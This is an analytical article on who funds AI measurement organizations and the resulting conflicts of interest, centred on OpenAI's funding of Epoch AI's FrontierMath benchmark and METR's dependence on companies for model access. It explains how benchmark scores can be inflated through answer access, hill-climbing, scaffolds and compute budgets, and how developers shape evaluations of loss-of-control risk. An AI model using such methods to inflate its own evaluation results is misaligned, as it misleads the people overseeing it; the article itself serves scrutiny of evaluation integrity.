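# Funding sources and conflicts of interest of AI measurement organizations

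## Who measures AI and who pays for it

AI measurement organizations publish figures on AI systems and the hardware that runs them, such as how much computing power went into training a model, how many chips a company owns, and how well a model writes software or solves mathematics problems. AI companies publish some of these figures themselves. Governments, investors and journalists turn to a fairly small number of outside groups for the rest, and to check what the companies publish. These groups pay for salaries and computing time with money from foundations, governments, investors and, in some cases, the AI and chip companies whose products they measure.

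AI measurement organizations fall roughly into four kinds. One kind, the tracker, keeps a public dataset on AI models, computing power, chips or data centers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, is a leading tracker. Most of its income comes from grants and donations, and its *Funders* page also lists work with AI companies and government agencies. The kinds overlap, since Epoch AI also builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which testers score AI models.

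An evaluator is an outside organization that tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims, often with access that the public does not have. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It is funded by donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no money from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in donation commitments in six months.

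Leaderboard companies publish rankings of AI models and sell private evaluations. Arena, formerly LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website compare answers from different models and vote for the better one, and Arena ranks the models by these votes. The company earns its revenue from paid evaluations for AI labs and other firms, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, put its annualized revenue at more than $100 million in *$100M in eight months*. Investors have so far supplied more money than customers. Arena had raised $250 million by January 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and it raised another $200 million that October, according to *HedgeCo.Net*'s *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

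Industry analysts sell their figures. SemiAnalysis, a research firm and newsletter, tracks chip production and forecasts the power capacity of data centers. AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research* lists SemiAnalysis's customers as AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors.

| Kind | Example | What it mostly measures | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Epoch AI | Models, computing power, data centers | Foundation grants and individual donations |
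| Evaluator | METR | Abilities and risks of advanced models | Donations; free model use from AI companies |
| Leaderboard company | Arena | Users' preferences among models | Venture capital; evaluations sold to AI companies and other firms |
| Industry analyst | SemiAnalysis | Chips, data centers and their costs | Research and data sold to investors and technology companies |

The last column describes only the examples, and other organizations of the same kind may be funded differently. An evaluator can also charge the companies it examines. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that needs steady business from these companies has a reason to assess them favorably.

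### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where companies pay for much of the research on their own products. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a measurement organization, the primary interest is producing a correct figure for the people who rely on it. Secondary interests include the renewal of a grant, a client's next order, early access to the next model, and fame. Most of these are respectable, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest. For AI measurement, a conflict of interest can be defined more simply as a tie that gives an organization or person a reason to favor one finding over another, whether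 or not the tie has any effect.

It is usually much harder to tell whether a conflict of interest has had an effect than whether one exists. People accused of a conflict tend to reply that money would never sway them, or that their critics should judge the work and ignore the funding. The National Academies reject both replies. Outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and people can be influenced without knowing it, so even a sincere denial proves little. Many of those who depend on a finding lack the expertise to judge the work, and those who have it may judge it too late to prevent harm.

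A conflict of interest does not show that an author's finding is wrong. The term describes the author's situation and implies no judgment of the author. A conflict is a reason to check the finding, and that reason is statistical. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) summarizes evidence that research funded by the drug, tobacco, food or chemical industries tends to favor the sponsor's product, even after accounting for other biases in the methods. A tendency across a whole literature does not identify which studies are wrong, and some of them are surely right.

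### Four ties that can pull on a finding

Financial ties are the easiest to see and include grants, contracts, investors' stakes and any shares the organization itself holds. The National Academies explain that conflict of interest policies concentrate on money because people can count it and regulate it fairly, not because it corrupts more than other interests do.

An evaluator can depend on a company for access without taking its money. METR refuses the companies' money, but it still needs their agreement each time it wants to examine their unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. Each company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information. METR set a relatively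 high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had shaped the exit option and its handling of redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candor counts in its favor, but readers cannot weigh the claims it left out.

National loyalty ties an organization to a state. The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and Epoch AI has advised a British ministry and the EU's AI Office. The tie doesn't have to be financial. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some evaluations, such as those testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, can require classified data. Anyone with a security clearance owes a duty of secrecy to the government that granted it, and a foreign government will notice this even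 if the evaluator never thinks about it.

Shared conviction differs from the other conflicts of interest because neither the organization nor its donors earn anything from an alarming result. METR states on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems broadly more capable than people. Donors who share this worry are more likely to give to METR than donors who don't, and the same is presumably true of people who apply to work there. An alarming result would therefore confirm what METR and its donors already believed.

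Bero and Grundy distinguish conflicts of interest from beliefs, which they regard as interests that every researcher has in some form. They describe a smoker's lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco in which a Scottish judge, in 2005, considered the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy think this gets things backwards, and they offer three rules of thumb for telling conflicts from other interests. First, a researcher can in principle eliminate a conflict, for example by selling shares, but can't eliminate convictions or training in the same way. Second, a conflict pushes in a consistent direction. Third, its effect can reach far beyond one person, because a sponsor amplifies one view across a field. They also cite an analysis of experts who had to step aside from US Food and Drug Administration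 advisory committees over "intellectual" conflicts. Every such recusal preceded a decision that favored industry, and no expert had to leave for supporting a drug or device.

Under the first rule, a conviction about AI is clearly not a conflict of interest. The answer is less clear under the other two. A belief that AI is dangerous pushes fairly consistently toward findings of danger, a belief that the danger is hype pushes the other way, and a foundation that holds such a belief can support a dozen organizations at once. It seems best to treat shared conviction as a separate category with its own remedy. Excluding everyone with a view on AI risk would leave few competent people to do the measuring. Including people with the opposite view is feasible and close to what Bero and Grundy recommend for beliefs in general.

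### Five points at which a payer can affect a finding

A tie of any kind can influence the work at five points. A company that provides access instead of money can exert influence at most of them as effectively as a paying client can.

1. The choice of question. Coca-Cola's sponsorship turned an entire field of obesity research toward exercise and away from diet, in Bero and Grundy's account.
2. The method. A company that sets the terms of a test can raise its model's score by allowing the model more attempts at each problem, without anybody falsifying a result.
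3. Access to data. The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI developed with OpenAI, turned largely on which problems and answers OpenAI could see.
4. Permission to publish. Earlier agreements between METR and AI companies obliged it to submit certain evaluation reports for the companies' review and approval, a condition that its 2026 report escaped.
5. Timing. A developer that opens a model to outside testers a few days before release rules out any test that takes a month.

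*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Its authors include staff of METR and Epoch AI, so this account comes partly from people who work in AI measurement and have an interest in better terms.

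Outsiders can see some of the five points much better than others. Critics can challenge a method that an organization publishes, but they cannot see a question that nobody asked or a report that a company declined to approve. Editorial independence, the right to publish a finding without the funder's approval, therefore protects less than its name suggests. It covers what a public document contains, but not whether there will be one or who chose the topic. Epoch AI, for example, seeks full editorial independence over what it calls publishable outputs, but says that some of its work, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics, stays private.

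### What a verification body would need

These conflicts of interest matter little for most purposes. Someone choosing between two chatbots, for example, loses little if a ranking is slightly off. They matter more when a figure could be used to show that a government is at fault.

If several states agreed to limit AI development, they would want a verification body to judge whether they were all keeping the agreement, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. No such body exists for AI. If one did, it could hardly rely on the parties' declarations alone, and outside measurement would be an obvious supplement.

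The treaty body would probably first want to know training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure suits a treaty because a ceiling on it is simple to write down. Next, the body would want to know how many advanced chips each party has and where they are, since these limit what the party could train in secret. It would also need measurements of what finished models can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a ceiling on operations would gradually do less to limit ability. Trackers, analysts and evaluators already produce all three kinds of figures for other customers and purposes.

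Such figures are often estimates. An outsider who wants to know the training compute $C$ of an undeclared model can multiply four quantities:

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, $u$ the share of that peak which the chips reach in practice, and $t$ the length of the training run in seconds. In a hypothetical case, the agreement sets the ceiling at $10^{26}$ operations. Satellite pictures and purchase records indicate 30,000 chips with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At full speed they would perform about $2.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, but chips never run at full speed, and satellite pictures can't show $u$. The tracker could defensibly assume either 30 or 50 percent. At 30 percent, the run comes to $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations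 and the state has complied. At 50 percent, it comes to about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and the state is in breach.

If the tracker published the higher figure and a rival government brought it to the verification body, the accused state could commission its own estimate, but that would take time and persuade nobody on the other side. It would be much quicker to ask who paid for the first one. If the tracker were Epoch AI, the answer would include American AI companies, a British ministry and an investment portfolio that holds AI shares. Those funding sources have no bearing on the true value of $u$, but they would still weaken the estimate's credibility, and not only because the accused state has a strong motive to change the subject. A state accused on the basis of a close estimate would be especially hard to convince. The National Academies observe that when plausible reasons support more than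 one answer, acceptance of a judgment may depend on whether people can trust whoever made it, and that even valid research may not be accepted if secondary interests are prominent around it.

More access would narrow the estimate, but it would also make the measurer dependent on the developer. The developer knows $u$, and a measurer who gets it from the developer relies on the accused party for the one quantity that decides the case, unless the measurer can check it independently. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies on four levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust, and place the best current practice at the lowest level. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which is roughly the standard that rival governments would demand of each other. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically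 or organizationally feasible.

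## FrontierMath: a benchmark commissioned by a company it tests

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to score AI models. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development, owns most of the problems, and makes some of the models tested. Agreements like this usually stay private, but a public dispute in January 2025 revealed the main terms of this one, so the case shows fairly clearly what a company can gain by paying for a benchmark.

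The problems are hard, and a computer program can check the answers. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report in *FrontierMath* that more than 60 mathematicians contributed and that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. Fields Medalist Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems and called them "extremely challenging". The benchmark's value depends on keeping the problems secret, because a model trained on a problem and its answer can get it right from memory, which makes the score a poor measure of the model's ability.

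### From the pilot to the o3 announcement

Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a FrontierMath pilot, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and provided money and technical expertise.

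Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on November 8, 2024. It had tested six leading models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, and none had solved more than 2 percent of the problems. The first four versions of the accompanying paper did not mention OpenAI's support.

On December 20, OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported that it had solved 25.2 percent of FrontierMath's problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper appeared the same day, with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions.

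In January 2025, a user named meemi complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had worked on the benchmark without knowing of OpenAI's involvement, and that Epoch AI had still not told them after December 20. *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) identifies meemi as an Epoch AI contractor. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized, and later that month Epoch AI published its clarification of the contract.

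### The terms of the contract

OpenAI owns the 300 problems. Epoch AI calls this typical of commissioned work, which is true of logos and software, but people taking an exam do not normally own the questions.

OpenAI also received the statements and solutions of all the problems except those in a planned holdout set, whose answers the company does not get, so that a tester can check its score. OpenAI could therefore test its models in-house as often as it liked. A developer with this access could train a model on the answers, which is the crudest way to exploit them. It can also run many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score, which engineers call hill-climbing. This somewhat inflates the score even though the model is never trained on the answers. Access to the problems also gives the developer a good research tool that its rivals lack.

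Epoch AI could not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Google and Anthropic therefore could not run the benchmark themselves and depended on Epoch AI to test their models. The restriction also kept outside mathematicians from checking the problems, which mattered a good deal in 2026.

Epoch AI kept the right to test any model on the problems and publish the results, so OpenAI had no veto over scores. But Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. By meemi's estimate, the revised paper went up about seven hours before OpenAI's livestream. For six weeks, readers took FrontierMath for a nonprofit's independent project, while OpenAI, which would soon report a record on it, controlled when they would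 learn about its funding.

Besiroglu at first said Epoch AI hadn't told contributors about OpenAI because of its contract, which did bar it from naming OpenAI publicly. But Epoch AI conceded in its clarification that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told only those who explicitly asked, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). OpenAI can't be blamed for that omission. In meemi's view, some contributors would have declined the work had they known, and others might have wanted more money, since people often accept less from a nonprofit than they would ask of OpenAI. Epoch AI had also told contributors to keep their problems out of email and online editors to prevent leaks, even though OpenAI was to receive a copy.

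OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but Besiroglu said that this agreement was verbal, and the written terms Epoch AI described did not include it.

### Whether OpenAI exploited its access

Epoch AI acknowledges that disclosure came late and that OpenAI had access no other company had. Critics also suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems or otherwise inflated its score, but they produced no evidence. Meyer quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained directly or indirectly on the material. OpenAI had not answered that question when Meyer's article appeared.

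Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, soon replied that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and that it had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data. This statement came from an interested party, and outsiders could not check it. The dates give it some support, because work on the benchmark had begun only around September 2024, and even meemi thought that this left very little time for the problems to influence o3. This timing argument is weaker for each later model, because OpenAI has had its copy of the problems ever since.

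Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that the o3 score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself. The economist Paul Romer thought this naive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argues that a scientist caught lying loses a career, whereas a company racing to dominate a market may need a lie to last only until it has an unbeatable lead. This is a fair reply to the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that OpenAI lied. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow Epoch AI to assess o3 independently, but Epoch AI tested the released model within three months.

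### What a 50-problem holdout set can detect

The holdout set was supposed to settle such questions, but Epoch AI's early statements about it are hard to reconcile. On December 20, as meemi recalls, Besiroglu wrote that the set had independent funding. In January he wrote that OpenAI had not seen the set and that it enabled Epoch AI to verify results independently, while Glazer said Epoch AI was still developing it. Days later, Epoch AI wrote in its clarification that it was finalizing 50 problems for the set, which OpenAI had also commissioned and would own. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. On this last account, the set was neither independently funded nor unseen. Plans may have changed between December and January, but Epoch AI did not say so in its clarification.

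Even a perfectly secret set of 50 problems would be a blunt instrument. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the 95 percent margin of error on that share, treating the problems as a random sample of their kind, is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.25$ and $n = 50$ this comes to 0.12, or 12 percentage points. A score of 25 percent on the holdout set is therefore compatible with a true ability anywhere between 13 and 37 percent. To detect an unfair advantage, a tester has to compare the holdout score with the score on the other 250 problems, and the error of both enters into the gap:

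$$1.96\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{250}\right)} \approx 0.13$$

The gap between a model's scores on the visible and holdout problems must exceed about 13 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If seeing the solutions had raised a model's score on the visible problems from 20 to 25 percent, a substantial distortion, the comparison would miss it about nine times in ten. It would detect a true advantage of 13 points only about half the time. A larger holdout set would help only to a limited extent, because the 250 visible problems alone contribute a margin of error of more than 5 points.

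Romer also pointed out that OpenAI had the statements of the 50 problems, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them, perhaps even the ones who had written them. The set can show whether a model benefited from Epoch AI's solutions, but not whether it benefited from solutions that OpenAI obtained for itself. No other company had the chance to obtain any.

Epoch AI has since published comparisons for several newer models. They cover the base set, whose three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, an expansion set of research-level problems. OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in the base set and the solutions to 237 of them. It had both the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in Tier 4, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and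 *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, both published in 2026.

| OpenAI model | Problems | Share solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Share solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in the first row, where over-fitting would mean that the model did better on problems its maker could have prepared it for. It also reports that neither gap for GPT-5.4 Pro is statistically significant. Both statements are correct, but they don't rule out an advantage. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro's gap is 10 points in the direction critics would predict, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from no advantage to one of 20 points or more.

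On Tier 4 the gap runs strongly the other way, which is odd, since nobody expects a company's model to do worse on the problems the company has. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, leaned in the same direction. Of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved at least once, five were ones that Epoch AI had withheld, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The simplest explanation is that the 20 withheld problems happen to be easier. If so, a modest advantage on the other 28 could hide behind the difference in difficulty. (In the base set Epoch AI chose at random which 50 solutions to withhold, so a systematic difference is less likely there.)

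A tester can control for differences in difficulty at little cost by running another company's model on the same two groups of problems and comparing the gaps. If the withheld problems are easier, they will be easier for a Google model too, so the comparison will leave only an advantage specific to OpenAI's models. The Tier 4 problems are best for this test because they meet Romer's objection, at least at first, though the problem statements pass through OpenAI's computers whenever Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model through OpenAI's own service.

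### The lower score of the released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On April 18, Epoch AI reported that in its own test the model solved about 10 percent of the FrontierMath problems, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had reported in December. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to check version numbers rather than to distrust benchmarks, but others were more critical.

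The results differed partly because Epoch AI and OpenAI had tested different models. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the December model was a prerelease version and that OpenAI said it had tuned the released one for speed. The test conditions also differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) or allowed more computing power per problem. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs and could only guess how they were set up.

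It also suggests that OpenAI may have used a version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. This can't be the whole explanation. A score of 25.2 percent on 180 problems means about 45 solved. If nearly all of those 180 problems are also in the larger set, an equally capable model under equal conditions would score around 15 percent on that set even if it failed all the added problems.

The computing explanation has the best support, because OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores also differed for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported 32 percent with a programming tool, and Epoch AI measured 11 percent. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former mathematics Olympiad medalist, relays Glazer's explanation that OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than ordinary users can. An Epoch AI employee commented on the essay that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and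 o3-mini had each contained two scores, one of at most 10 percent and one of at least 25. The higher o3 score made the headlines, but Epoch AI's 10 percent roughly agrees with the lower one.

Epoch AI has found effects of similar size in other organizations' benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the same model's score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, varied by up to 15 percentage points depending on the scaffold. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80 percent through some hosting services and below 40 percent through others.

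Training on the problems would not explain the drop well. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems in Epoch AI's April test, so a model that had memorized them should have done well there too. The more reasonable complaint is that OpenAI's public chart compared scores obtained under different conditions. The chart showed 25.2 percent for o3 beside 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch AI had tested those earlier models in November with its own setup, while OpenAI chose the conditions for o3. Some of the jump came from progress in the models and some from more generous test conditions, but a reader of the chart could not tell how much came from each. A company can make this kind of comparison with any benchmark it can run itself, and OpenAI was the only company that could do so with FrontierMath because it had paid for the benchmark.

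Epoch AI published a score less than half as high as the one OpenAI, its funder, had advertised. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's funding bought favorable scores.

### Errors in 42 percent of the problems

The largest known fault in FrontierMath is errors in its problems, which have no obvious connection with OpenAI's funding. Before the benchmark's launch in 2024, Epoch AI commissioned second reviews of a random sample of problems and found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2 percent and used 10 percent as a conservative estimate of the error rate.

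Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through them, and version 2 followed on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent, leaving 338 in the benchmark.

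Secrecy probably let the errors last, because few people are allowed to read the problems, and most of those people wrote or reviewed them. But publishing a problem does not ensure that its errors are found quickly. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out a faulty formula in the first public sample problem. The writer found it within five minutes, four months after Epoch AI had posted the problem. The problem's author accepted the correction but objected that the writer had gone too far in calling the problem nonsense.

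Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 work with OpenAI, which makes OpenAI a partner in correcting the benchmark. OpenAI had good reason to want an audit, since it owns most of the problems and errors in the answer key lower its models' scores. But the choice of problems to re-examine can favor the company supporting the audit. If reviewers begin with the problems on which one company's models disagree with the key, they will mostly find the errors that lowered that company's scores.

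In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. It regraded models' earlier answers to one, and corrected the statement of the other and retested every model that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4. Only OpenAI models gained from either correction. Those models were among the strongest at mathematics at the time, and Epoch AI had applied the corrections to other companies' models as well, so the result can be explained without favoritism. Still, Epoch AI found the faults because it was looking closely at an OpenAI model.

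The full audit seems to have avoided this problem. It covered the whole benchmark, and scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. An audit slanted toward OpenAI should have moved its models up in the rankings.

The errors also offer a better test for leaked answers than the holdout set does, because a model that has memorized the solutions will repeat the wrong ones too. A guess has less than a 1 percent chance of matching the key, so a model that reproduced several of the old key's wrong answers would be suspect, unless models from other companies had made the same mistakes. The rise in scores after the corrections is mild evidence against memorization. Where a correction changed only the answer key, a model could gain from it only if it had given the correct answer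 instead of the one on file.

### Epoch AI's other clients

Epoch AI aims to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidize them. It spends the profits mainly on its public research. Its funding page lists the following work with AI companies and investment firms.

| Organization | Work | Year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Development of FrontierMath | 2024/25 |
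| OpenAI | FrontierMath data audit; verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems | 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report | 2024/25 |
| Google DeepMind | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Evaluation of its AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath | 2026 |
| xAI | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark | 2024 |
| Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs | Consultations | 2025/26 |
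| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in reinforcement learning | 2025 |

Having several rival clients is safer than having one. Epoch AI would lose business with Google DeepMind if it favored OpenAI, and vice versa. But rivalry gives no protection where the clients' interests coincide. All four AI companies benefit if the public believes that AI is advancing quickly, and none would welcome a finding by Epoch AI that benchmark scores mean little. Investment firms have a healthier incentive because they want accurate forecasts, although they would presumably like to have them before anyone else.

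The evaluation of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 is the clearest test of whether a paying client gets a better score. xAI paid for the work and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement, kept complete editorial independence, and published a score of 2 percent on Tier 4. Network errors and timeouts had affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted those as wrong. When timeouts disrupted its test of GPT-5.2 Pro half a year later, Epoch AI instead ran the model by hand on the ChatGPT website. It gave its reasons in both cases (the Grok 4 test was urgent), and Grok 4 solved so few problems that the lost ones can hardly have changed its score much. But a tester makes many such choices, and they could decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

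Epoch AI has a different conflict of interest when it studies other makers' benchmarks, because it builds and sells benchmarks itself. Before June 2026, a finding that competitors' benchmarks were unreliable would have made its own look better. This conflict is milder than the one over FrontierMath because SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond are public. Anyone who doubts Epoch AI's figures can download the tasks and repeat the test, which nobody outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could do with FrontierMath.

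### The promises after the dispute

In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for questions. In June, its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* that Epoch AI would also keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access to them, either by publishing the benchmark or by offering access to any company for a fee. He acknowledged that confidence in the results of OpenAI's models had diminished because OpenAI was the only company with access to FrontierMath.

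Tier 4, which followed in July 2025, did not meet the new standard. OpenAI had commissioned it under the old arrangement and has exclusive access to more than half of it. Sevilla had named Tier 4 as part of the existing deal, and Epoch AI disclosed the terms, so this broke no promise. But it extended the unequal access to a harder set of problems, on which companies and commentators now track record scores. OpenAI still uses the benchmark in its publicity. Its *GPT-5.2 for science and math* advertised a score of 40.3 percent on Tiers 1–3 as a new state of the art.

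FrontierMath: Open Problems is a fairer test of the promises. Epoch AI launched this collection of unsolved research problems in July 2026. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, funded the pilot, and three outside mathematicians judged whether the submissions were notable enough. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI owns the whole benchmark and sells verifier access to anyone who wants it, according to its *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

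Epoch AI has kept its promise on ownership here, and its promise of equal access if that means making every company the same offer. In practice, OpenAI could privately check as many attempts as it liked, while others with a solution had to email Epoch AI and ask it to run the verifier. This advantage is smaller than the one OpenAI had with the original benchmark, because an unsolved problem has no answer to leak. It still matters because some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof, and a company that can run one freely has more chances to find its weaknesses. To guard against this, Epoch AI waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to the main chart. It could make access more equal by giving every company it tests a number of free checks.

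Another benchmark from 2026 largely avoids this difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test built on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and cataloged on a public website. Every company can read the questions, so a funder gets no private access to them.

Epoch AI's public disclosure has been good since January 2025. It states OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the pages for the original benchmark, has added a conflict of interest statement to the 2024 announcement, and named the sole buyer of its verifiers without a scandal forcing it to. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether Epoch AI keeps its promise to contributors, because it has to do so in private correspondence with the mathematicians it recruits.

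## Free access and computing credits from the companies under evaluation

Even an evaluator that takes no company money needs the company's permission, a lot of computing time and usually some internal documents to examine a model before its release. It also hopes to be invited to examine the next model. Free model use, computing credits and early access are all payment in kind. METR relies on such support, although it has strict rules on money.

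### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR refuses company money, including donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, according to its *Why donate?*. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from AI companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations supplied less than half of its funding. The newer rule is safer because AI company employees often own shares in their employer. METR has also committed to reducing its other conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

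Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. Several companies gave METR free access for research even when it was not evaluating any of their models. The companies supply this access as tokens, the units of text they use to measure and bill model use. METR calls its free tokens "significant" on its website but gives no dollar value.

METR needs tokens to test models, but it also uses free tokens for research and engineering. Capable models can write software and analyze data, so the free tokens save METR money it would otherwise spend on staff or computing time. As models get better at this work, free tokens become more like a donation of money.

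The number of tokens a model may use can also change its test results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. A company that gave testers many tokens for a coding benchmark and few for a test of dangerous abilities could make the same model look both capable and safe.

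METR needs companies' help for most of the work it is known for. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. Without the developer's cooperation, METR has to wait until the model is public, and it sees none of the company's internal data.

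METR's access also helps it raise money. According to METR's *Updates*, the donations it announced in August 2026 will pay for evaluating companies' monitoring systems, conducting risk assessments and investigating AI incidents, among other projects. Much of this work would require the companies' cooperation. If they stopped giving METR access, it would have less to offer its donors, so refusing the companies' money does not make its income entirely independent of them.

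METR competes for staff with the companies it evaluates. Barnes wrote that METR needs people who might otherwise work at leading AI companies, and that rising pay there makes them hard to recruit. A METR researcher may therefore be examining a former or future employer, a tie that rules about donations don't address.

### Where a company can stop or change a report

A company's first chance to block an evaluation comes before any work begins, because it does not have to invite anyone. It can also offer less access than it promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12, 2026, that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to host outside evaluators with access like that of employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a British evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised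 the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators could hardly insist on the rest, since OpenAI did not have to give them any access.

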